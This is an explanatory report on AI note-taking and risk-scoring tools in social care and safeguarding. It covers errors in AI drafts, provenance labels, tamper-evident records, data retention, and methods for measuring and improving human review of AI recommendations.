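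Some social workers skimmed these drafts for about two minutes and pasted them into the council's system, while others checked them line by line and saved no time. The institute warns of "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented in official records", in a passage quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*.

Interviews cannot show how often the tools make mistakes, because social workers can describe only the errors they noticed. Measuring the error rate would require comparing a sample of finished notes with the recordings. None of the interviewees thought that errors remained in their own notes, but some had seen possible errors in colleagues' notes, so some social workers may be too confident in the accuracy of their own.

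The interviews also cannot show whether the tools are worse than people. Parker accepts that a tool, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as or better than those of an overstretched social worker. Most councils' evaluations don't show this either, because they concentrate on time saved.

Ontario's auditor general found that most of the AI note-taking tools approved for the province's doctors produced inaccurate, incomplete or invented notes, according to the OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026). Of 20 suppliers, nine had tools that invented information about a patient, 12 had tools that recorded something incorrectly, and 17 had tools that missed key details about mental health, according to the blog Crooks and Liars (2026). These figures count suppliers whose tools failed at least once in simulated conversations, not the share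 of notes with errors.

The 17 omissions are the most worrying for safeguarding because, unlike an invented sentence, an omission leaves nothing on the page for a reader to question. Even one missing word can reverse the meaning. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a patient whose scan showed "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a serious nerve condition, but the tool left out "null" and recorded demyelination.

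### Checking against the recording

When a social worker checks an AI draft from memory, errors in the draft may already have changed that memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details impaired their memory of the incident and influenced how they perceived it. Actively looking for errors largely reduced these effects, as did watching body-camera footage.

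A social worker who was in the room should remember more than someone who read a summary, but may have made four other visits since. It therefore makes sense to check the draft the same day and replay the recording for any passage that could affect a decision.

Some teams have time to replay the whole recording. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports on a pilot in Swindon, where the average time to write up a care assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5. The assessment conversation fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. Listening to a 30-minute recording once would still leave two of the 2.5 hours saved on writing. The department gives no accuracy figures for the pilot and doesn't explain why the conversations became so much shorter. Checking the write-up against the recording can't recover anything the person didn't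 have time to mention.

### How one false sentence spreads

In an invented case, a social worker visits a mother who is behind with her rent. The mother says night shifts have left her "dead on [her] feet". The social worker skims the tool's draft and misses a mistake in it.

| Where the text appears | What it says | What the next reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Visit note, 4 May | "She reported suicidal thoughts." | Her actual words |
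| Assessment, 20 May | "Mother has a history of suicidal ideation." | That the only source was one drafted note |
| Risk form, 3 June | "Parent's mental health a concern: yes (12 points)" | Where the "yes" came from |
| Risk score, 3 June | "45 MEDIUM" | That the correct score was 33, which is low |

On 3 June a manager sees a note, an assessment and a score that all seem to agree. Suppose the odds that the children were at risk started at 1 to 50, and each independent warning would triple them. Three independent warnings would give odds of 27 to 50, a probability of 35%. A single true warning, however often staff copied it, would give 3 to 50, or about 6%. This warning was false, so it should not have changed the odds.

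If the manager rings the mother and discovers the mistake, correcting the score still leaves the claim in the assessment and the visit note, where the next person to fill in the form will find it. Each copy needs a link to its source so that a correction reaches all of them. Hopkins argues in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that checks that look only at the final decision can come too late to catch such a claim.

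The council could label each sentence "drafted", "edited" or "verified". "Drafted" would mean that software wrote it and nobody had checked it. "Edited" would mean that a person had changed it, and "verified" would mean that a named person had confirmed it against a stated source. The label would have to stay with the sentence when someone copied it. With these labels, the colleague who wrote the assessment would have seen that nobody had checked the claim about suicide, and the risk form could have blocked it.

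If a social worker skims a draft for two minutes and marks it "verified", the mark does harm, because a false sentence now looks reliable. "Checked against recording, 4 May" is a more honest label if they made that comparison, and "read through, 4 May" lets the next reader know to be careful if they didn't. An "edited" mark is even weaker evidence that the draft is accurate, since the social worker may only have corrected the spelling of a name.

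Marks of origin also don't separate what a person said from how it was interpreted. In *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, Lacey (2026) reports discussions in which councils, suppliers and other organisations found it hard to distinguish what a person said, what the AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded. "She reported suicidal thoughts" presents the tool's inference as the mother's own statement. If the note had quoted her words, "dead on my feet", and put the inference in a separate sentence, most readers would have seen that her words didn't support it.

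A tool's settings can change what a note includes even when the tool makes no mistake. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council, told the CELCIS webinar that his council's tool offers several templates. The general one keeps remarks about the weather and football, while the formal one for staff supervision removes them. Removing small talk is useful, but a template could also remove a casual remark that matters, such as a mention of a new lodger. The record should therefore name the template used.

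The council should keep the tool's first draft of a note, as it should with drafted reasons. According to Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers*, California requires police forces to keep the first drafts that AI writes of their reports, and to disclose on each report whether they used AI to write it.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, wants witnesses of fact to declare that AI has neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* explains that checking the final text for obvious errors would not be enough. Social workers who relied on AI notes to remember a visit could find the declaration hard to sign. However, the proposal covers civil proceedings, and most child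 protection cases go to the family courts.

### Showing that nobody changed an entry

Staff may want to change a record after a death or a complaint. An append-only record lets them add entries, including dated corrections, but not alter or delete old ones. This stops ordinary users, but a database administrator may still be able to change the record directly.

A chain of digital fingerprints can reveal such a change. A fingerprint is a short code that the computer calculates from an entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. In a toy version that anyone can check by hand, each letter has a value, from 1 for a to 26 for z, and we add up the values of all the letters in the entry. We then multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the letter total and keep the last three digits. The first entry's fingerprint is just its letter total.

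| Entry | Letter total | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ranked low | 103 | 0 × 7 + 103 = 103 | 103 |
| 2. Left at low | 114 | 103 × 7 + 114 = 835 | 835 |
| 3. Found injured | 141 | 835 × 7 + 141 = 5,986 | 986 |

Suppose a manager later changes the second entry to "Raised to urgent", which has a letter total of 176. The entry's fingerprint should now be 897, but the record still shows 835. If the manager replaces that too, the third fingerprint should be 420 instead of 986, so hiding the change means recalculating every later fingerprint as well.

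A manager with full control of the database could do that. The council therefore needs to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the manager's control, such as an external auditor. If the auditor holds 986 and the record now ends in 420, someone has changed it. The auditor doesn't need to see the file, so this reveals nothing about the person.

The toy is easy to cheat because many different texts have the same letter total. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character fingerprint. Nobody has found a practical way to write a different text with the same fingerprint.

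The chain shows only that nobody altered an entry after the system stored it. It would preserve the false sentence about suicidal thoughts if that sentence was in the first version. It cannot reveal a phone call that nobody recorded, or a lie that someone wrote at the time. If a council advertises its record as "tamper-proof", readers may trust false entries more.

An unchangeable record can also conflict with the law. Under the UK GDPR, people can have inaccurate information about them corrected and, in some cases, erased. The mother could reasonably object if everyone who opens the file sees a mention of suicide. The original sentence explains the wrong score, so the council could keep it in a restricted archive and show only the corrected sentence in everyday use. If the council has to erase the original, it can delete the text and keep its fingerprint, so the rest of the chain can still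 be checked. A dated entry should explain the gap.

### Reading your own file

The mother is the only other person who was in the room, so she may be the best check on the note. Patients, not doctors, caught the errors that Digital Trends describes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted by BASW, also points out that records can help people understand important events in their lives and seek redress. Under UK data protection law, the mother can ask for a copy of the information the council holds about her. Showing her the note soon after the visit would be even better, because she would still remember what she said.

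Sending a person a copy of their record can be dangerous if someone else reads it. In the earlier case of the 79-year-old woman with bruised arms, her nephew might open a letter or know the password to her online account. A social worker could let her read the file at the day centre instead. The record should note a safe way to contact her, and staff should check that note before they send anything.

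The nephew also has a right to information about himself, and the file describes him gripping her arms. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets a council withhold social work records if releasing them would be likely to prejudice its work by causing serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. Other exemptions may apply during a police investigation. He could infer even from the sentence "we are withholding some records" that somebody had reported him, so staff need advice before they reply.

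A parent who asks for a child's file raises a similar problem, because the parent may be the abuser. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, an organisation can withhold information about child abuse from a parent if disclosure would not be in the child's best interests.

The council can generally withhold information that identifies the neighbour who reported the bruises, unless she agrees to its release or it is reasonable to release it without her agreement. Removing her name may not protect her, since she may be the only person who saw the bruises over the garden fence that weekend. But if the council removes the whole passage, the woman cannot challenge what the neighbour said. The council could summarise the concern without the details that reveal its source, and record what it removed and why.

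Access inside the organisation also matters. Luz, the Spanish woman who received low ratings, held back partly because some of the officers knew her. A council can restrict a file to the staff who need it and log everyone who opens it, so a relative who works in another department cannot read it without being recorded.

### How long to keep it, and where

Data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, but in safeguarding that can be a very long time. In England, councils must generally keep the case record of a child in care until the child's 75th birthday, and an adult who spent years in care may have no other account of why it happened.

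Not every recording needs to be kept for decades. A recording can capture a mother's voice, her children in the background and whatever she said about her sister. Dumfries and Galloway Council tells its supplier to delete transcripts within 90 days, and can ask for earlier deletion. The final note stays in the council's system under its usual retention rules.

Deleting the transcript removes the best evidence of what the person said. Under a 90-day limit, the transcript of a visit on 2 March is deleted on 31 May, so if the woman's daughter complains in September, nobody can check whether the tool invented a sentence. Some of the people Lacey consulted thought fuller records and transcripts could help settle disputes. A reasonable compromise would be to delete routine recordings early, but keep a recording for longer if the person disputes the note or if it supports a decision to raise or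 lower their protection. Staff should make that choice before the deletion date, because few complaints arrive within 90 days.

The supplier may also hold information that the council will need later. *When AI Comes To The Coroner’s Court* (2026), an article by the law firm Weightmans, warns healthcare providers that months or even years after an event, they may have to identify which product and version they used and how it influenced a decision. If those details exist only on the supplier's servers, the council could lose them when the contract ends.

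Under the UK GDPR, a supplier that processes data on a council's behalf must return or delete the data at the end of the service, as the council chooses. The contract should require regular exports in a format that other software can open, including the displayed outputs, versions, drafts, corrections and fingerprints. Before letting the supplier delete anything, the council should check what it already holds by opening an export and trying to follow one old case. Regular exports also protect the council if the supplier goes bankrupt.

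An export won't usually include the model, so years later the council may be able to show what the tool produced but not run it again. This makes the saved output more important.

### What staff write when they fear blame

A detailed record should show when a manager ignored a warning, but it can also make the last person to handle the case look responsible for everything that went wrong. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports that social workers bear full responsibility for using these tools but lack training and guidance. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that they could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors that began in the software.

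Some of those errors, such as Parker's example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries, are almost impossible for one person to find. If a tool describes fathers' anger a little more mildly than mothers', each note may look acceptable, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared hundreds of them. The council or supplier can make that comparison, but a social worker with 20 families cannot.

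Staff who expect blame may write to protect themselves. Compare two invented entries about the same afternoon:

- "Concerns discussed. Appropriate advice given. Will continue to monitor."
- "I did not reach the GP. I moved the visit to Thursday because I had two emergencies today."

The second entry is far more useful to the colleague who takes over the case. But it also records a delay, so if the visit comes too late, an investigator can quote it against the worker who wrote it. If the employer disciplines that worker for the delay and ignores the two emergencies, other staff will learn to write entries like the first. Some may also start marking every case urgent, since people seldom lose their jobs over a false alarm, and the queue would then no longer show which cases are most urgent.

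The record should include the conditions managers set for checking notes, such as the time allowed. Suppose a social worker records ten 45-minute visits a week. Listening to all the recordings would take 7.5 hours. If the employer allows five minutes to check each note, or 50 minutes in total, it is partly responsible for a false sentence that the social worker misses. A record that gave only the social worker's name and the word "verified" would hide this.

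*Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which the Department for Education published on 20 November, is non-statutory guidance for England. Isabelle Trowler, the department's chief social worker, said at the launch that organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI. For note-taking, that would mean paying for the time it takes to check the notes. An employer should discipline someone who falsifies an entry, but a social worker who admits to missing a false sentence gives the council its best chance of finding the same error in other files.

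## How can an organisation test and improve human review?

When a social worker admits missing an error, the council learns about that error and perhaps a few like it, but not what share of errors its staff catch. The figure it is most likely to have is how often staff agree with the AI, which hardly helps in estimating that share.

### Three teams and 1,000 recommendations

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, such as whether to open an enquiry, and 50 of them are wrong. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it, and overriding a right one creates an error.

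Suppose three teams each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Team A accepts them all and leaves 50 errors. Team B overrides 50 at random. On average, it corrects 2.5 wrong recommendations and reverses 47.5 right ones, leaving 95 errors. Team C overrides exactly the 50 wrong ones and leaves no errors. Teams B and C both have an agreement rate of 95%, the figure that officials give for VioGén. A team with that rate could leave anywhere from 0 to 100 errors.

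Two measures distinguish the teams. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the spoil rate is the share of right recommendations that they override. The table adds a fourth team, which overrides 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 38 of the 950 right ones.

| Team | Agreement rate | Catch rate | Spoil rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50 |
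| B | 95% | 5% | 5% | 95 |
| C | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| D | 93.2% | 60% | 4% | 58 |

Team D leaves more errors than team A, which did nothing, even though team D sounds competent. If w is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the catch rate and s the spoil rate, the share still wrong after review is w(1 − c) + (1 − w)s. Review therefore reduces errors only if wc is greater than (1 − w)s. Here right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the spoil rate. The more accurate the tool, the more selective reviewers need to be about overriding it. With a worse tool that got 200 of the 1,000 wrong, team D would cut the errors from 200 to 112.

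The formula counts every error equally, but safeguarding staff would not. Suppose 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations are false alarms and 10 are missed cases. A team that catches all the false alarms and none of the missed cases has a catch rate of 80%, the same as a team that catches 30 false alarms and all 10 missed cases. An organisation should work out both rates separately for each direction, especially since the Allegheny screeners coped better with scores that were too low.

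Researchers also use agreement as a measure. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, though it also reports their accuracy. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes that organisations check how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, why they do so, and how long they spend. It warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily good and should be interpreted alongside individual cases.

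### Second review of a random sample

The catch rate is hard to measure because the council has no list of the wrong recommendations. One way to estimate it is to have a second person decide some of the same cases.

Re-examining past decisions can reveal errors that reviewers missed, as it did at a court in Los Angeles. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a contest. Only 6% of people sued over debts there respond, so court staff, who spend about four minutes on each case, are often the only check on the creditor. In a study by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained law students re-examined 188 default judgments that the court had granted. They found that 4% had a major defect that should have prevented any judgment. The 188 cases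 included a random sample of 92 requests, six of which had defects that serious, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on any of the grounds the researchers examined.

Checking only rejected cases would have revealed nothing about how court staff reviewed creditors' claims, because the staff rejected none. The same lesson applies when people review a computer's recommendations.

In a hypothetical council, staff accept 950 of 1,000 software recommendations and override 50. Experienced colleagues then reassess all 50 overridden cases and a random 100 of the accepted ones, without seeing the software's output or the first decision. They support 30 overrides and reject 20. They also find that four of the 100 accepted recommendations were wrong, which suggests about 38 errors among the 950. The software therefore made about 68 wrong recommendations, of which staff caught 30, or 44%. Staff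 also wrongly overrode 20 of about 932 correct recommendations, or 2%.

The council could have learned from the overrides alone that review helped a little, since staff corrected 30 errors and created 20. It had to check accepted cases to find the errors that staff missed. But four missed errors in a sample of 100 accepted cases is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 10%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 24% to 74%. The council needs a larger sample before it praises or blames anyone.

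Cases that the software never flagged are harder still. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, 40 of the 8,860 without a flag were at risk. A random sample of 200 of those 8,860 would have a 40% chance of including none of the 40. It makes more sense to sample heavily from people just below the cut-off, or people staff have raised concerns about, and more lightly from everyone else. The council must then weight the results to reflect each group's size.

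Second reviewers also make mistakes, which matter most when real errors are rare. If 2% of accepted recommendations are wrong and the second reviewer misjudges 3% of all cases, the apparent error rate will be almost 5%. Worledge and colleagues therefore had three people examine each case separately and took the majority view. Even with written guidelines, pairs of reviewers agreed only 88% of the time on whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time.

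A majority can also be wrong. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, set up the same language model in eight ways and had each version sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. On 191 questions, all eight versions agreed with one another but not with the human coders. Colleagues trained by the same manager could similarly share a blind spot.

Some cases have no single right answer. When an MP asked about a women's refuge in financial crisis, the human coders filed the question under crime, while three versions of the model chose social welfare, and either label is defensible. Dropping such cases from a test can raise the measured accuracy even if the model's answers stay the same. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight versions agreed, the main version's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. A council should report how many cases its reviewers disputed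 and keep those cases in the test.

Another difficulty in safeguarding is that the second reviewer has only the file and cannot ring a neighbour about a bruise seen months earlier. The review therefore tests how staff weighed the recorded facts, but gives little evidence of whether they looked for more. Reviewing some cases within a few days of the decision would help, because the second reviewer could still ring the neighbour.

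### Test cases with known errors

An organisation can avoid the uncertainty about right answers by writing cases itself and attaching wrong recommendations to some of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a similar test by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

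| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced misread more than half of the mammograms the AI had labelled wrongly. The review cautions against applying these figures to practice because the AI was simulated. Users would presumably soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time.

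Test results also depend on who takes the test. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker bias or none. A council should therefore test its own staff on cases like their own, rather than assume they will show as much bias as online workers.

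*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares American military cadets with the general public, has a design worth copying. Participants identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile and record their answer. They then see a recommendation, which the researchers have made right or wrong at random, and either keep their answer or change it. The first answer shows whether the advice misled a participant or they were already wrong before seeing it.

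A safeguarding version might use 20 closed or invented cases, six of them with wrong recommendations. If one lead catches four of the six, her true catch rate could be anything from about 22% to 96%, so the organisation should pool results across staff rather than rank individuals. It should also ask what each person looked up. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents writing software. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

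Test cases have their own biases. People tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested, which would make the catch rate look too high. The tests also include only the errors that their author thought of. Hiding test cases in the live queue would deal with the first problem, but reviewing invented cases would take time away from real children.

Software can write test cases cheaply. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on synthetic cases that experts had checked, and presents this as a safe way to see how clinicians respond to AI before they use it on patients. Those cases were text, so the trainees had no scans to read. Written safeguarding cases have a similar limitation, because someone has already decided which details to mention, whereas a social worker on a real visit has to notice signs such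 as a flinch.

The same cases can serve as training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that doctors practise with intentionally wrong AI recommendations. Once staff have seen the answers, the organisation needs new cases for its next test.

### Following what happened afterwards

Outcomes are the most important measure, but also the easiest to misread. Grimon and Mills calculate that most children in California whom investigators first confirmed as victims of maltreatment between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. This figure can make screening look less effective than it is because, like the count of VioGén deaths, it starts from the worst outcomes and leaves out the reports that staff rightly closed. Some of the earlier reports may also have contained nothing alarming.

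As in Spain, effective protection can make a correct decision look like a false alarm. If a lead closes a case and nobody visits again, the file will show no harm, even if harm is occurring in the house. Investigators also find problems in families they visit that they would miss in families they leave alone.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that experiments can hold the task constant but make it unrealistic, while in studies of real decisions it is hard to isolate what the researchers want to measure. The same trade-off applies to tests of human review. Because the three methods have different weaknesses, a poor result in both a random sample and a set of test cases is much more convincing than a poor result in only one.

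A single school can do little of this. The school in the earlier example had 16 correct flags a year. If its designated safeguarding lead wrongly dismissed one in eight, that would be two pupils, too few to distinguish poor review from bad luck. Thirty schools using the same product would have 480 correct flags between them, so a council, a group of schools or the supplier is better placed to run the test.

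### Deciding before seeing the output

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual remedies for poor review: an independent judgement before the recommendation appears, documented reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, a manageable workload, and audits of accepted cases. It calls these interventions "known", but researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

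The first has the most evidence, though that evidence comes from other fields. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people think before they accept an answer, such as asking for a preliminary decision. Among 199 participants, these steps reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with simply showing explanations. They worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

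*First Impressions* (2026) studied AI summaries of consumer reviews. The summaries swayed people most when they came first, and often did not change the opinions of people who had already read the reviews. Forming an opinion first can protect people from a wrong summary, but it may also lead them to ignore useful information in a correct one.

*Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing steps can also make automation bias worse. Busy staff may look for ways round them.

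Changing the wording of the output may be simpler. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Both groups tended to comply when a biased system told them to call the police, but their decisions remained unbiased when it only flagged a risk of violence. Clinicians still made some use of flags from an unbiased system. A school product could likewise report that a pupil typed a certain phrase at 11pm, without adding "urgent: contact parents".

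*A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) proposes that forensic mental health experts control the order in which they see information, because being aware of their own biases is not enough. In a safeguarding team with a long queue, the lead may not have time to write a view on every case before seeing the AI's recommendation. Hiding the recommendation on one case in ten until the lead has written a view would take less time. It would also give the organisation a running record of how often leads change their minds after seeing the recommendation.

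### Links to the evidence

Worledge and colleagues built an assistant to help court staff review the debt cases. It checks each legal requirement, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and highlights the passage it relied on in the original document. The software first looks for the quotations, discards any it cannot find in the file, and only then writes its explanation.

The researchers tested it on 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Some students, chosen at random, had the assistant. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and about 26% faster on the average requirement, with no detectable rise in confidence. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some on questions that unaided students had answered correctly.

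Students with the assistant caught only slightly more of the serious defects. They rejected 9 of the 11 cases that should have failed outright (82%), while students without it rejected 8 (73%). The difference was clearer in the 18 cases where the creditor had asked for too much money. Students caught 17 of these with the assistant and 11 without it.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that the links made the difference. The control group had no assistant, and nobody used a version without links. The time limit may also have favoured the aided students, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

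There are other reasons to think that links to source records help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that explanations of how an AI reached its answer do not reliably reduce this. A link makes checking quicker, whereas an explanation may only make the answer more persuasive. For AI-drafted case notes, a button beside each sentence could play the matching part of the recording. However, software can only link to what has been recorded. A debt file should contain the date of the last payment, but in safeguarding the fact that matters may be one that nobody wrote down.

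### Reasons for agreeing

No published trial seems to have tested whether writing a reason for agreement makes reviewers more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A form that requires a paragraph to override a recommendation but only a click to accept it creates the same obstacle. Asking for one specific fact in both cases would remove the imbalance, provided that staff do not fill the box with stock phrases.

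Recorded reasons can also help managers understand why a reviewer changed their mind. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists recorded why they had revised their first reading after seeing the AI's. Some who changed their classification said that the AI's reading had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. Similarly, a lead who writes "the alert made me check the file, and I found two earlier ones" has found new information, while one who writes "the score was high" has mostly been reassured.

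### Time and volume

No one seems to have run a trial of protected time either. In the debt study, unaided students with up to ten minutes a case rejected more of the defective cases than the court had with about four minutes. But the students also had an explicit checklist and recent training, so it is impossible to say how much the extra time contributed.

Having too many cases can change how reviewers work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with subject expertise 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had marked, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that focused on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses.

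The amount of human review needed depends heavily on the software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At ten minutes a case, that is 65 hours against 49 for every 1,000 cases, a difference a buyer would not have expected from accuracy alone.

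Sending few outputs for human review does not prove that a tool is good. Yorke applied one rule, "send anything with a score below 0.99 to a human", to the eight versions of the model. The rule sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs for review, depending on the version. With the version that sent 0.9%, the remaining outputs were hardly more accurate than the full set (68.7% against 68.5%). With the main version, which sent 36.0%, the remaining outputs were 83.6% accurate, against 69.6% for the full set. Part of the difference may come from how Yorke extracted the scores, and no human reviewed any outputs in the experiment.

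If managers cap the number of cases each reviewer handles, they also need to decide what happens to the rest. Letting the software decide them would make those decisions fully automated. It is safer to pay for more review time or use the tool for fewer decisions.

### Authority to suspend the tool

Somebody needs the power to switch the tool off. If a broken database query produces 40 bad scores, overriding them one at a time is a poor response. Yorke notes that the EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to suspend them under specified risk conditions. There is no trial evidence on what difference this power makes, but a test of review seems unlikely to protect anyone if nobody can act on a bad result.

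The organisation should agree in advance what would trigger suspension of the tool. Triggers might include corrupted inputs, a new version that nobody has tested, or a sample in which reviewers wrongly change more recommendations than they correct. A council could let the safeguarding lead suspend the tool for a day and require a senior manager to decide what happens next. The tool in the 10,000-person example correctly flags 160 people a year, so suspending it for a fortnight would mean about six fewer correct flags. The team also needs to be able to do the work without a score.

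### Green's criticism

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, doubts that any of this is enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that people are bad at the oversight these policies require. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its errors, which is harder than making the prediction. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Green also criticises guidance that treats a decision as automated if the human agrees too often. An organisation that responded by setting a quota for disagreement could easily turn team A into team B.

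Green's second argument is that the promise of human oversight makes a bad tool look safe enough to buy. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does change some, concerns about its quality remain despite the judge's discretion.

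Oversight can also shift blame downwards. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief himself said the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use the software.

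Some of this evidence applies only weakly to safeguarding. Much of it measures how well people predict, often in laboratories, whereas a safeguarding lead may override a score because of a fact the tool never had. Green replies that if a tool leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the tool. That works for a missing standard field, but no form can include a field for everything a neighbour might say. The Colorado trial challenges the evidence more directly, because harm to children fell when staff had the score and were completely free to ignore it. Grimon and Mills found that the gains were concentrated in complex reports, including those about which staff had expressed uncertainty. However, the trial involved daily team meetings in one county, so it is not much of a guide to decisions by a lead working alone.

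The charge about blame is harder to answer, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) partly accept it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, they warn of arrangements that give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and divide the work into at least three layers. In a council, the safeguarding lead would correct individual outputs as they arrive. Developers and managers would look for patterns across many cases and change the tool or the working conditions. Compliance staff would enforce the law and the contract. A social worker might then be responsible for catching a false sentence in one note, but not for detecting a bias that shows only across hundreds of notes.

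Faas and colleagues use a test by Sterz and colleagues to assess the individual reviewer. Under this test, a reviewer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions (which an exhausted person may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly. An employer controls many of these conditions.

Official requirements are less specific about results. Yorke examined 37 UK and EU documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave many of the measures and pass marks to suppliers and public bodies. In an example from a UK testing framework, a tool passes if reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The tool in the three-team example would pass with 95%, whichever team checked it.

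### Refusing to use a tool

Green would keep human oversight but require agencies to prove that it works before they rely on it. An agency would publish a report justifying the tool, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and the public would help decide whether to approve the tool. Experiments would begin with lay people, then move to practitioners, and monitoring would continue after adoption. An agency that could not show that the tool improved human decisions would not use it. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in businesses, similarly treats the reviewers' success rate as something to measure or state openly as an assumption. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone.

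The test has to compare staff alone, the tool alone, and staff with the tool. The debt study did this, and the table shows accuracy on three of its seven requirements.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proved, and claim in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address proved | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

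On the first two, the students and the assistant together did slightly better than either alone. On the third, the students made the assistant's results slightly worse. The differences between the last two columns are small enough to be chance, but a council could read its own results in the same way. If staff with the tool do no better than staff alone, and save no time, the council has no reason to buy it. If the tool alone does best, the council should find out why reviewers are changing right answers to wrong ones before it considers removing the reviewers, because test cases leave out facts that staff would discover by making a phone call.

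Waiting for proof can also do harm, because if a tool like Colorado's does reduce injuries, every year of delay leaves some children worse off. A council can limit that harm by testing the tool first on closed cases, then giving it to a random selection of teams or referrals and comparing the results. It should decide beforehand what result would make it stop using the tool, because people may later have a contract or a reputation to defend.
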